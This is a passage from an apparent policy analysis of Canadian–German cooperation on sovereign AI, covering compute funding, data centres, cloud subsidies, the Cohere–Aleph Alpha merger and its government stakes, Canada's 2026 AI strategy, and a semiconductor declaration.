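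If Canada and Germany ordered chips together, they would still be small customers compared with the American cloud companies, though a larger order might get them served sooner. Germany has so far gone to Nvidia on its own. It signed an AI partnership with the company at an investment summit in Berlin in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit*).

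Norway and Finland, two of the most likely new members, also belong to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative from 2025 to secure supply chains for AI, chips and raw materials, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. The EU has joined too, and The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France objected most loudly, calling the pact an attempt to colonise Europe. A country can reasonably belong to both groups, because it may want American chips without wanting American companies to run its government's email. But the overlap means that nobody in the alliance is seriously planning to do without American chips.

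### Data centres

Ottawa launched a C$2 billion Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in December 2024. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), up to C$1 billion goes to public computing, including C$705 million for one large Canadian-owned supercomputer. Another C$700 million helps companies build commercial data centres, and C$300 million was to pay part of Canadian businesses' computing bills.

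The government has since added money, though less than some accounts suggest. *Canada's AI Efforts in 2025* (Burns, Reingold and colleagues, 2025) describes C$925.6 million in the 2025 budget as an additional investment. According to the department's figures, the government had already set aside C$800 million of that, so C$125.6 million was new. The larger increase came in November 2026, when Ottawa added C$700 million to the fund for computing bills, bringing it to C$1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*. These additions bring the total to about C$2.8 billion.

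Construction is progressing more slowly. Ottawa expects to have the supercomputer by 2031, and in June 2026 it was still finalising its partnerships for large commercial data centres. The figures below, from the national strategy and Josh Scott's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026), show how much of Canada's capacity is still only planned. The planned projects may overlap, so their figures cannot simply be added together.

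| Megawatts | What the figure refers to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | AI data-centre capacity in Canada | Available in 2026, by Boston Consulting Group's estimate |
| 500 | Sovereign compute for Canadian AI companies | Promised in the November 2026 budget |
| 850 | Large data centres in partnership with Ottawa, by 2030 | Proposed |
| 1,200 | Data centre in Saskatchewan by the telecom company Bell | Planned |
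| 2,300 | Possible later size of the partnership data centres | Proposed |
| 5,500 | What Canada's commercial users will need by 2030 | Estimate in the national strategy |

If the partners build all 850 megawatts on time, they will cover about 15 per cent of the estimated need. Ottawa expects large foreign companies to supply much of the rest and says it will keep welcoming their investment.

Germany also has public and private projects. The research centre in Jülich opened JUPITER, a supercomputer with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, in September 2025. Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia built a data centre for industrial AI in Munich with around 10,000 chips. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, announced an €11 billion data centre in Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin. Chancellor Merz wants more, and called digital sovereignty in AI "a truly existential question" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Chancellor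 Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI*).

Pooling could do more for data centres than for chips. A company can train a model almost anywhere, since a delay of a fraction of a second in receiving data matters little. Canada's cold climate makes cooling cheaper, and more than 83 per cent of its electricity comes from renewable and low-emission sources. German companies could train models there and keep their sensitive data at home. But Ottawa admits that Canada's grid currently has little power to spare. Canada has since moved towards sharing with Europe as a whole by agreeing to join the EU's supercomputer programme, as McLauchlan (2026) reported in October in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*.

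Companies can also build across the Atlantic without an alliance. In 2025 the Montréal manufacturer Hypertec announced a $5 billion plan for over 2 gigawatts of data centres in Europe, with nearly 100,000 GPUs. Even at two kilowatts each, including cooling, the GPUs would need only about a tenth of that power, so the 2 gigawatts are probably a distant goal.

### Cloud services

Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing. Canada has smaller providers such as ThinkOn, Denvr and eStruxture, and Germany has Schwarz Digits, IONOS and Deutsche Telekom. None of them offers nearly as wide a range of services as the American companies, but they could offer their customers more if each government treated the other country's providers as trustworthy. A Canadian bank could then use a German cloud provider, or a German bank a Canadian one, and providers in both countries would have more revenue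 to spend on improving their software.

In November 2026, however, Ottawa began favouring Canadian-owned computing providers over foreign-owned ones. Its expanded fund now pays up to 80 per cent of a company's computing bill if the provider is Canadian-owned, makes decisions in Canada and keeps data there. It pays up to 50 per cent if the provider is the Canadian subsidiary of a foreign company, according to McIntyre (2026), in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*. In the fund's first phase, both kinds of provider qualified for 67 per cent. Under the rules McIntyre describes, the rate is the same for German and American subsidiaries.

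On a bill of C$100,000, a startup would pay C$20,000 itself if it used a Canadian provider and C$50,000 if it used a German company's subsidiary. The German company would have to cut its price by 60 per cent, to C$40,000, to bring the startup's share down to C$20,000. A spokesperson for the department said the definition applies only to this fund. The Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, wants Ottawa to use similar criteria for federal contracts in general. That would make it much harder to keep the June strategy's promise to open procurement to allies.

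### Models

The strongest models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, are not far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) compared benchmark scores in December 2026 and put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and none are Canadian or German.

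Canada has Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments and that merged with Germany's Aleph Alpha later in 2026. The German government hopes to get new models mainly from a competition, the €125 million Next Frontier AI Challenge. SPRIND, the government's agency for breakthrough innovation, chose ten teams for it in July 2026. Three are German, the other seven come from Britain, France, Switzerland and Italy, and none is Canadian.

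SPRIND pays the money in three stages over two years (SPRIND, 2026). All ten teams get up to €3 million each, up to six of them then get another €8 million each, and up to three finalists get a further €15.5 million each. The total is up to €124.5 million, and a team that completes all three stages can receive up to €26.5 million. SPRIND required every team to propose an approach at least ten times better than existing ones on an important measure, such as data or energy use. Jano Costard, who runs the agency's challenges, said that if Germany copied what the leading labs did five years ago, it would end up five years behind.

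SPRIND's competition is a sensible way to spend a very small sum. Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup, raised US$1.1 billion in a single early round, more than thirty times what a SPRIND winner gets. SPRIND calls its money "a launchpad, not the endgame" and plans to help the three winners raise €1 billion each from public and private investors. If that works, a Canadian government fund could invest alongside German ones. Opening the next competition to Canadian teams would be simpler and would cost almost nothing.

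### Applications

The two countries are strongest in the application layer. Germany has SAP, one of the world's largest makers of business software. Canada has OpenText in the same field, Clio in legal software and Ada in customer service. According to Ottawa's strategy, 26 per cent of small and medium-sized German businesses have adopted AI, compared with about 8 per cent in Canada.

A Canadian company that sells AI tools to manufacturers might therefore find more customers in Germany than at home. Helping it do so costs little, and trade fairs have already had some success. Canadian exhibitors at the 2025 Hannover Messe, an industrial fair, generated over C$260 million in business by Ottawa's count. But an application that sends queries to an American company's model depends on that company no matter who wrote the application, so selling more of them would make Canada and Germany richer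 but not more sovereign.

### Two small budgets and a large one

If Germany matched Canada's C$2.8 billion in compute funding and the two governments pooled the money, they would still have far less than one American AI company raised in a single share sale. At about 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, the joint budget would be roughly US$4 billion, spent over several years. Anthropic raised about US$81 billion when it went public in November 2026, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The joint budget would be about 5 per cent of that, and some 40 countries would have to contribute as much as Canada to raise the same amount.

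The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic will spend its money on much besides computing and public money can attract private investment. Even so, two middle powers cannot outspend the leading American companies, and adding Norway and Finland would not change that.

### Is it worth pooling anyway?

Ottawa's case for the alliance starts from this problem. In the national strategy, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada calls AI "a game of scale" and argues that democracies that pool research, talent, compute and purchasing power could offer a credible alternative to the dominant companies. *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) similarly argues that each country should develop the digital capabilities it most needs and cooperate closely with trusted partners on the rest. SPRIND's Johannes Otterbach wrote, about Europe alone, that three billion-dollar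 AI startups were not enough and that the continent needed thirty.

If the alliance aims to compete with Anthropic or OpenAI at the frontier, the figures above are a strong argument against it. The better argument for the alliance is that a country needs a fallback if a supplier cuts it off, which requires much less money. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* reported Carney's warning that AI "could be weaponised against us" if Canada kept depending on technology it does not own. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Digitale Außenpolitik* (2026) ("Digital foreign policy") cites threats over the satellite service Starlink and blocked access to AI as dangers to national security. The foundation, which is close to Germany's Greens, wants Europe to respond by developing common standards with middle powers and countries in the Global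 South.

A fallback does not have to be as good as what it replaces. A ministry that lost its American AI service could run a downloaded model on servers in its own country and be only some months behind. It would mainly need enough computing power and people who know how to run the system, both of which countries could quite easily share. But the best downloadable models come from Chinese companies, which could stop releasing them, and many governments would hesitate to use them for sensitive work. That is a good reason for the alliance to pay for an open model of its own.

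Supposedly sovereign data centres also rely on American chips. The Canadian companies Bell, Cohere, Hypertec and Buzz HPC announced a "sovereign AI" project that runs on Nvidia's platform, according to Telecompaper's *Bell, Cohere, Hypertec, Buzz HPC partner to boost sovereign AI*. If Washington banned chip exports to Canada, the project could not add or replace Nvidia chips. But the chips already installed would keep working, probably for years, while an American cloud provider could close an account in a day. Owning the machines therefore would give Canada time to find another supplier, but it does not make the country independent.

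Joint purchasing might help more with data centres than with chips. Banks won't lend to data-centre developers until customers commit to large, long contracts, so developers prefer big foreign companies with good credit to small Canadian startups. Ali Asaria of the startup Transformer Lab told BetaKit that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price". Ottawa's answer is the 500-megawatt plan in the table. As Scott describes it, the government would probably group startups together and guarantee that somebody buys the computing power they have promised to use. Canada and Germany could do this jointly, with a larger group of customers and two governments behind the guarantee. They would gain from pooling without anyone having to beat Nvidia, but neither government has proposed it.

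Canada and Germany may find it hard to agree, because each wants its own national champions. Canada is planning its own supercomputer, Germany is running its own competition for new models, and both subsidise domestic companies. Some duplication is useful, since two suppliers are safer than one. But each country is spending money on things it could share, and the Canadian rule that favours Canadian-owned clouds makes sharing less attractive. Ottawa's "build-partner-buy" policy is to build at home whenever possible and turn to allies or existing products where that makes more sense, so German companies would not expect many Canadian contracts.

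Sovereignty also has a cost for users. Börje Ekholm, the head of the Swedish telecom company Ericsson, told Reuters that sovereignty as a label "can actually be a trade barrier". Ericsson sells network equipment worldwide, so he has an obvious interest in open markets, but he is right that somebody has to pay if a company switches to a smaller, more expensive supplier. Canada's subsidy moves that cost from the company to the taxpayer. Ekholm added that no country can be fully sovereign alone, which is a fair argument for an alliance.

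In *Canada and Europe Need to Build a Firewall Against US Tech Coercion* (Perspectives Journal, 2025), Drew Mitnick and Teresa Eder argued that waiting would cost more than investing now, and that Canada and Europe can protect themselves against American interference only if they start now. They noted that Carney had dropped Canada's digital services tax under American pressure. A larger group could probably resist such pressure better as long as its members refused to make separate deals with Washington, but a non-binding alliance cannot prevent such deals.

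The members would also have to agree on what sovereignty means. The Canadian Shield Institute's *What Canada Can Learn From Europe on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) contrasts two official definitions. The EU's requires freedom from "undue reliance on external actors", while Canada's requires the capacity to make independent decisions "regardless of where technologies are developed, hosted, or supported". A government that used an American cloud but could leave when it wanted to would be sovereign under the Canadian definition, but might not be under the EU's. The rules of Canada's compute fund also treat a German cloud as foreign.

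## April 2026: the merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha

On 24 April 2026, ten weeks after the signing in Munich, the Toronto company Cohere agreed to take over Aleph Alpha, a much smaller German company. Both sell language models to businesses and governments. Canada has since promised to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, and Germany is taking a stake for one euro. The companies had reportedly been talking since 2025, so the declaration probably did not cause the merger, though the governments' partnership may have shaped its terms.

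### The two companies

Toronto-based researchers founded Cohere in 2019, according to Fortune (2026). One of them, chief executive Aidan Gomez, had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Cohere, which does not make consumer chatbots, mainly sells Command, a family of models that a bank or ministry can run on its own computers without sending data outside. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, attributes about 85 per cent of Cohere's revenue to private installations of this kind.

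Sacra puts Cohere's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its active contracts, at US$240 million in 2025, up from US$62 million the year before. Investors valued the company at US$6.8 billion in August 2025, according to PSP Investments' *Cohere raises $500M at $6.8B valuation*, and at about US$7 billion a month later.

Aleph Alpha was also founded in 2019. It was based in Heidelberg and employed about 200 people at four German sites, according to Business Wire. A news story republished by Infinity Compliance says that many Germans first saw it as their country's answer to OpenAI, but that it stopped developing large general-purpose models and turned to specialised applications for businesses. The only published revenue figure is less than €1 million for 2023, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news item on the merger.

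Cohere valued Aleph Alpha's customers more than its sales. Many are public bodies in the European Union, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company called these relationships a major reason for the merger. Aleph Alpha had also designed an alternative to the way language models usually split text into short pieces, called tokens, before processing it. The usual method often splits unfamiliar languages and unusual terms badly. Aleph Alpha says its alternative, the Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformer (HAT), handles them better. That could be useful for a German public authority whose files contain many long legal compound words.

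### From a rumour to a signed agreement

Earlier in April, the German business newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the companies were in talks and that the German government would become a leading customer of the merged company. The Globe and Mail soon reported the same, citing unnamed sources. When BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, asked Cohere about the reports, the company said it did not comment on rumours. According to BetaKit's managing editor, Sarah Rieger, it added that it regularly met companies and institutions as part of Canada's "sovereign tech alliance with Germany". Solomon's office also declined to comment, but said the two countries were working closely together on trusted AI.

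Cohere's remark is the most direct public link between the merger and the governments' cooperation. It suggests that the alliance led to meetings in Germany for Cohere's managers, but it is unclear whether they met Aleph Alpha's managers that way or already knew them well.

Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced the deal in Berlin on 24 April and called it a merger, but Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) reported for Reuters that Cohere had agreed to buy Aleph Alpha for an undisclosed price. Cohere's finance chief, Francois Chadwick, told Reuters that Cohere was bringing Aleph Alpha in and would merge the two companies. The retailer Schwarz Group, a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, promised €500 million for Cohere's next funding round.

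The companies took almost five more months to agree on the final contract, which Gomez announced on 16 September at ALL IN in Montréal. Riehl (2026) reported in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that regulators still had to approve the deal and that the companies expected to complete it by the end of the year.

Neither company appears to have announced completion by early December. On 3 November, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada wrote in a release of Cohere's growth "following its merger with Aleph Alpha", which suggests the merger was already complete. But in October Aleph Alpha was still using its own name when it released Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026). In late November the German press agency dpa described the merger only as agreed.

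### Who owns and runs the merged company

Cohere's shareholders are to hold about 90 per cent of the merged company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 per cent, according to Handelsblatt. Doolpa's *Cohere Acquires Germany's Aleph Alpha at $20B Valuation* (2026) quotes the technology news site Sifted, which described the deal as an acquisition "dressed in merger language" to suit the politics around it. The division of shares supports that description, as does the merged company's name, which will be Cohere.

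The Financial Times reported a combined value of around US$20 billion. On paper that makes the 10 per cent worth about US$2 billion, a high price for a company whose known revenue is so small. The combined value is also more than 80 times Cohere's recurring revenue in 2025, which implies that investors expect very fast growth.

Germany got a larger share of the management roles than of the equity. The company will have more than 1,000 employees and headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and it will keep Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office as a research centre. Gomez remains chief executive, while Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, is to become chief operating officer and its co-founder Samuel Weinbach chief research officer. Weinbach's appointment matters most for Heidelberg, because the chief research officer usually has a large say in where a company does its research.

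### What Schwarz gains

Schwarz has an interest in the merger beyond its shares. Its technology division, Schwarz Digits, runs STACKIT, a cloud service it sells as a European alternative to Amazon and Microsoft. In Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse*, the companies said they would offer the merged company's models on STACKIT. A German hospital, for example, could then rent both a model and the computers it runs on without using an American cloud.

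This fills a gap for STACKIT, because customers increasingly choose a cloud partly for its AI models, and Schwarz, a supermarket group, is unlikely to build a strong one by itself. Schwarz is also building a data centre in Germany with room for 100,000 AI chips, according to CFi.CN, and needs customers for it. If Cohere trains or runs models there, Schwarz will recover some of its €500 million as cloud fees.

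Sacra describes the €500 million as "structured financing", which usually means a custom mix of loan and share purchase. Schwarz has not published the terms, so outsiders cannot tell what share of Cohere the money will buy or what happens if the company does badly.

Cohere announced the funding round, its Series E, on 29 October, with a target of up to C$7 billion (Cohere, 2026). Dina (2026), in *'Frontier fatalism'*, reported that the Schwarz companies led the round and that Nvidia, Inovia Capital and Prosperity7 Ventures, the venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, were investing again. Cohere declined to say how much it had already raised, but Chadwick told Bloomberg it had raised "most of it".

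Press reports gave two valuations, US$20.5 billion and C$35.7 billion. The first, about C$28.7 billion, is investors' valuation of the company before the new funding, and the second adds the full C$7 billion. If Cohere raises all of it, the new investors will own about a fifth of the company. If the valuation also includes Aleph Alpha, which seems likely, the German company's former shareholders will own roughly 8 per cent.

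Trinh (2026) reported in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* that Gomez said the round made Cohere "the largest AI company outside the United States and China". By valuation, Cohere passes France's Mistral only after raising about C$5 billion of its C$7 billion, and it may not have that money yet. Mistral raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of about C$33.7 billion, including the new money.

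### What the two governments have put in

Canada had supported Cohere well before the merger. Sacra's *Cohere at $150M ARR* mentions $240 million from the country's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy. In September 2025, the state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada and the investor Nexxus Capital Management together committed US$100 million, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025).

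The new investment is much larger. On the day Cohere announced its funding round, Carney committed the government to buying up to C$1.6 billion of the company's shares (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). That is about twice what Schwarz, the lead investor, promised in April, but at the new valuation it would buy Ottawa only about 4.5 per cent of Cohere.

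Ottawa will pay in stages and will require regular reports on whether Cohere is keeping its promises. By 2030, Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and spend at least C$1.7 billion on additional computing infrastructure there. It must also keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters and continue to work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Ottawa has leverage because it can withhold the next payment, but it will lose most of that leverage after the last payment. The government has not said how much it has paid so far.

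Germany's stake became public on 26 November, when the magazine Der Spiegel reported it and Wildberger's ministry confirmed it. The federal government will buy a stake in Cohere for a symbolic euro, with the finance ministry's approval, and will get far-reaching special rights in return, according to *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* ("Federal government takes a one-euro stake in AI company Cohere") (Knauth, 2026), which draws on dpa. A ministry spokesperson said that Cohere had committed to helping make Germany more competitive in AI and to securing jobs, research and investment there. The government is also considering a larger stake, which *Symbolischer Preis, großer Einfluss* ("Symbolic price, great influence") (2026) describes as much larger.

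| Date | Investor | Form of support | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 2024 compute strategy | Canada | Help with computing costs | $240 million |
| September 2025 | Business Development Bank of Canada, with Nexxus | Investment in a funding round | US$100 million between them |
| October 2026 | Canada | Shares, paid for in stages | Up to C$1.6 billion |
| November 2026 | Germany | Stake with special rights | €1 |
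| Under review | Germany | Larger stake | Not published |

Governments sometimes hold a "golden share", which lets them veto a few important decisions, such as the sale of a company or a move abroad. Germany's euro may buy similar rights, but neither the ministry nor Cohere has published a list of them. Cohere had already promised such an arrangement in September. Cohere (2026) mentioned "governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" in its release on the final agreement.

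Cohere may have had two reasons to give the German government special rights for one euro. Germany can block a non-EU company's purchase of a German one if it reviews the deal and sees a threat to security, and it could also become a very large customer. Either would be reason enough to offer the rights, though nobody involved has said that they were given in exchange for approval or business.

Neither government appears to have published a commitment to buy from the merged company. This is a significant gap because Handelsblatt's original story was about Germany as a customer. Government contracts would bring in revenue every year, unlike Ottawa's C$1.6 billion, which can be spent only once, and would show other buyers that the product works.

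The two governments' conditions could also conflict, because both want jobs, research and investment at home. Carney's office called the investment "for Canadians, by Canadians", while Gomez had promised a "Canadian-German champion" six weeks earlier. Cohere can hire in both countries while it grows quickly, but cutting staff would disappoint one of its government shareholders.

### How sovereign is the result?

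The best argument for calling Cohere's products sovereign is that customers can run them on their own servers. When a ministry does this, Cohere holds none of its data and so cannot hand any over, even under a court order. If the contract and the software allow it, the ministry could also keep using the model after Cohere went bankrupt or a government told Cohere to stop serving Germany, though without updates or support.

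In June 2026 Anthropic pulled its top models from foreign markets. AFP's *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without sovereign tech* (2026) reported that Gomez then warned that Europe could become technologically irrelevant without sovereign AI. Gomez sells sovereign AI, so he had a commercial interest in the warning, but customers outside the United States had lost access to models because of a decision they had no part in.

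Cohere's ownership is more international than the word "sovereign" suggests. It has more than 60 investors, according to a count by the data firm CB Insights that Trinh cites. They include Nvidia and, since 2025 or earlier, the venture arms of AMD and Salesforce, all American. Owning a small share does not in itself allow any of them to order Cohere to cut off a customer. A sale of the whole company to an American buyer would be a bigger danger, which the Canadian headquarters condition and the German special rights may both be meant to prevent. Whether they would prevent it depends on contracts that nobody outside has seen.

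Nvidia has far more influence as a supplier than as a shareholder, because the merged company will depend on American-designed chips, as the two countries' other AI projects do.

Rieger asked whether the merger would bring Cohere under the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR. Both laws already apply to foreign companies that sell in the EU, so Cohere had to comply for its European customers anyway. Cohere also does business in the United States, so American authorities could try to use the Cloud Act to demand data from it. They would get little data from customers who run the models themselves, but possibly more from those who use Cohere's own cloud service.

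The merged company's weakest point is the quality of its models. When asked at ALL IN, Weinbach said that it could be a true rival to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this was why they were joining forces. The evidence in late 2026 was against him, as American models led overall and Chinese models led among those that anyone can download. Carney's office wrote that the money would let Cohere develop "far more advanced models", which more or less concedes that its current ones are behind. The full C$7 billion is about US$5 billion, or about 6 per cent of what Anthropic raised in its share sale in November.

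The Chinese models are in some ways a bigger threat to Cohere than the American ones, because they can also run on a customer's own servers, which is Cohere's main selling point. A company can download a Chinese model that is only months behind the best. Cohere has to persuade that company to pay for a weaker model in return for a trustworthy supplier, a contract and help with installation. That is an easy decision for a defence ministry, but a car-parts maker may well choose the better model.

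Cohere's sales suggest that many organisations want what it offers. Recurring revenue grew by more than 165 per cent in the year to September 2026, and the company reports 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier. They include the Royal Bank of Canada, Fujitsu and the German submarine maker TKMS. It is hard to explain why customer numbers grew so much faster than revenue unless the new customers are much smaller than the old ones or Cohere has changed how it counts them. Still, revenue growing that fast is good evidence that a model need not be the best in the world to sell. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026) ("Schwarz Group invests heavily in AI start-up Cohere") describes a strategy built on business customers instead of the mass market.

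Canadian critics worried instead that the merger would make Cohere less Canadian. Rieger asked who would control its data and algorithms, and whether hundreds of millions of public dollars had gone into a national champion that would become a joint venture or, at worst, a "branch plant" sending its innovation and capital abroad. The terms have resolved most of these concerns. Cohere's shareholders keep nine-tenths of the merged company before the new funding, and Ottawa has made the Canadian headquarters a condition of its investment.

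Germans have more reason to ask the same question. Their best-known language-model company is becoming a minority part of a Canadian one, and a German authority that buys from Cohere will still depend on a foreign supplier. Chadwick answered in April that the company would work with European infrastructure and meet Europe's sovereignty requirements. Scheer argued that customers would no longer have to leave control of their AI to "a single provider or jurisdiction". That is a reasonable answer for a customer who fears the US government but trusts the Canadian one, which is roughly Wildberger's position.

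### What the declaration had to do with it

The declaration may not have prompted the merger, even though the ministers signed it in February, the companies announced their deal in April, and they completed the contract at a conference to which Ottawa had invited Germany as guest of honour. Doolpa, relaying a report by the American broadcaster CNBC, dates the start of the companies' talks to nearly a year before the April announcement, around the middle of 2025 and months before Solomon and Wildberger launched the Digital Alliance. This date should be treated with some caution because Doolpa is a weak source that gives an outdated figure for Cohere's previous valuation, but nothing else in the public record contradicts it.

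According to the same account, the talks sped up because of changes inside Aleph Alpha. Its co-founder Jonas Andrulis stepped down in 2025, and in February 2026 the company made Scheer co-chief executive alongside Reto Spörri. The declaration also came in February, so the internal changes, the declaration, or both could have sped up the talks.

The companies also had commercial reasons to merge. Aleph Alpha had stopped competing on large models and needed a partner that still built them. Cohere wanted European public-sector customers, and Schwarz wanted something to sell on its cloud. These reasons would have existed without the declaration. Investors were keen on sovereign AI in any case, as Mistral's €3 billion shows.

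Cohere and Aleph Alpha would probably have merged without the two governments' cooperation, perhaps a little later. The cooperation more plausibly affected the terms. Without it, Cohere might not have named Berlin as an equal headquarters or offered the German state special rights for one euro. Having two friendly governments may also have made investors more confident that the merger would be approved. Canada's C$1.6 billion is harder to attribute to the partnership, because Ottawa was already backing Cohere in 2024 and wanted a national champion of its own.

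For now, the strongest evidence that the two governments were involved comes from after the deal, when both decided to become shareholders. Minutes of the meetings that Cohere mentioned, or a German purchase contract signed before April, could show how much the governments contributed to the merger, but neither is public.

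## June to August 2026: semiconductors and the wider strategic partnership

While Cohere and Aleph Alpha were still negotiating their final contract, the Canadian and German governments extended their cooperation beyond their digital ministries. Canada published a national AI strategy on 4 June 2026. Officials from the two countries' industry and economics ministries signed a declaration on semiconductors on 29 June, and on 7 July Carney and Chancellor Merz opened talks on a broad partnership agreement. As far as is publicly known, neither government set aside money for joint AI work in any of these three steps.

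### Canada's AI strategy

Carney presented the strategy, *AI for All*, at a Toronto hospital, and Solomon promoted it in Montréal the next day, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Solomon had first promised the strategy in the autumn of 2025. The accountants' body CPA Ontario, in *AI for All* (2026), put the wait at roughly nine months, and the government received more than 11,000 submissions during its public consultation.

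The strategy is mostly about getting Canadians to use AI. Ottawa wants the share of businesses using it to rise from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034. Even in the leading Nordic countries, only 29 to 42 per cent of small and medium-sized businesses use it. AI is spreading quickly enough that 60 per cent may not look high by 2034, but Canada starts from a weak position. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada cites a study that ranked the country 44th of 47 for AI training and literacy. Among Canadian firms that do not use AI, 78 per cent don't see how it would benefit what they sell.

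The headline of a news report republished on cfa.ca, *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups*, gives the strategy's approximate cost. The main sums in the strategy add up to about that much, excluding a C$500 million financing programme at the Business Development Bank of Canada and money from the 2025 budget.

| Measure | C$ million |
|---|---|
| Help with companies' computing bills | 700 |
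| Regional programmes for adopting and commercializing AI | 500 |
| Growth fund that can buy shares in Canadian AI companies | 500 |
| First "AI mission", on health | 200 |
| Two health data projects | 200 |
| Commercialization at the national AI institutes | 130 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 |
| Creative technology programme | 50 |
| Digital skills for schoolchildren | 30 |
| Total | 2,360 |

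All of this is for domestic use. International partnerships are the last of the strategy's six pillars and the only one without a dollar figure for any planned measure. Ottawa calls Germany its "anchor partner" in Europe through the Sovereign Technology Alliance, a more prominent description than it gives Britain or France, but attaches no money or privileges to the title. Ottawa also promises to lead an international effort to invest in open-source AI, which could eventually give the alliance's members a shared model if someone funds it.

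German companies that hope to sell to Ottawa will also face its "Buy Canadian" policy, which the strategy uses to make the federal government a major customer of Canadian AI firms. Those firms have reason to be cautious too. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported that in February 2024 Ottawa gutted its last programme for buying from innovative companies, after departments consistently failed to spend what they were supposed to.

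Some experts criticised the strategy for lacking detail and omitting intellectual property reform, and unions wanted more help for workers whose jobs AI may threaten. Ottawa promised privacy and online safety laws and a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products, but not a general AI law like the EU's.

### The semiconductor declaration

Carlos Leitão and Stefan Rouenhoff signed the joint declaration of intent on semiconductors in Montréal, on the sidelines of an International Energy Agency conference on energy efficiency. Leitão is parliamentary secretary to Joly, the Canadian industry minister, and Rouenhoff holds a similar post under Reiche, the German economics minister. Joly and Reiche had signed the February declaration on strategic industries themselves. The June signatories' lower rank may mean that semiconductors were a lesser priority, or just that Leitão and Rouenhoff were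 going to the conference anyway.

According to the Government of Canada, the two countries will set up a framework for policy dialogue on semiconductors and cooperate more closely on investment, industrial development, technology and research. They also want to help startups and small and medium-sized companies grow. Canada's release gives no funding amount, specific project or deadline, and neither government appears to have published the declaration itself.

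The release also does not specify which chips the two countries mean. "Semiconductors" covers both the cheap chip that controls a car window and an Nvidia processor that costs tens of thousands of dollars. Leitão mentioned AI in his statement, but Rouenhoff did not. He spoke of supply shortages and disruptions, which have badly hurt German carmakers in recent years. The German government may therefore care more about a steady supply of ordinary chips than about AI.

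The Canadian government links the chip declaration to AI, saying it "aligns with the objectives" of *AI for All* and listing the Digital Alliance, the AI declaration and the Sovereign Technology Alliance as background. But it says the chip declaration builds on Joly and Reiche's February declaration, and it quotes neither Solomon nor Wildberger. Coordination should be easier in Ottawa, where Joly and Solomon share a department, than in Berlin, where Reiche and Wildberger run separate ministries.

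The strategy suggests that chips were not originally part of the AI partnership. In its survey of Canada's partners, published less than four weeks before the signing, Ottawa named Japan as the country offering opportunities in semiconductors. For Germany, it listed critical minerals, clean energy, aerospace and defence.

### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip starts as a design. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia use specialised software to plan a circuit with tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it usually sends the finished design to TSMC to be manufactured.

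Meanwhile, other companies purify silicon until it contains less than about one foreign atom per billion, grow it into a large crystal and slice that into thin discs called wafers. TSMC builds the circuits on each wafer layer by layer. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material, projects a pattern onto it, etches away what it does not need, adds new material and starts again. This takes hundreds of steps and often more than three months. A factory that can make the most advanced chips costs more than US$20 billion.

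In the next stage, packaging, the manufacturer cuts up the wafer and mounts each processor beside stacks of very fast memory, on a base with extremely fine wiring. An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data, so the memory and the wiring matter nearly as much as the processor. Only three companies make this memory in large quantities: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

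Finally, server makers put the packaged chips into machines and connect thousands of them. They increasingly use photonics for these connections, sending data as light because electrical signals over copper lose too much energy at high speeds.

| Stage | Germany | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Infineon, mainly for cars and power supplies | AI chip designers such as Tenstorrent |
| Silicon and wafers | Wacker Chemie, Siltronic | Planned silica mining in Manitoba |
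| Factory equipment | Zeiss mirrors, Trumpf lasers | Little |
| Fabrication | Large plants, but not for leading AI processors | Small, specialised lines |
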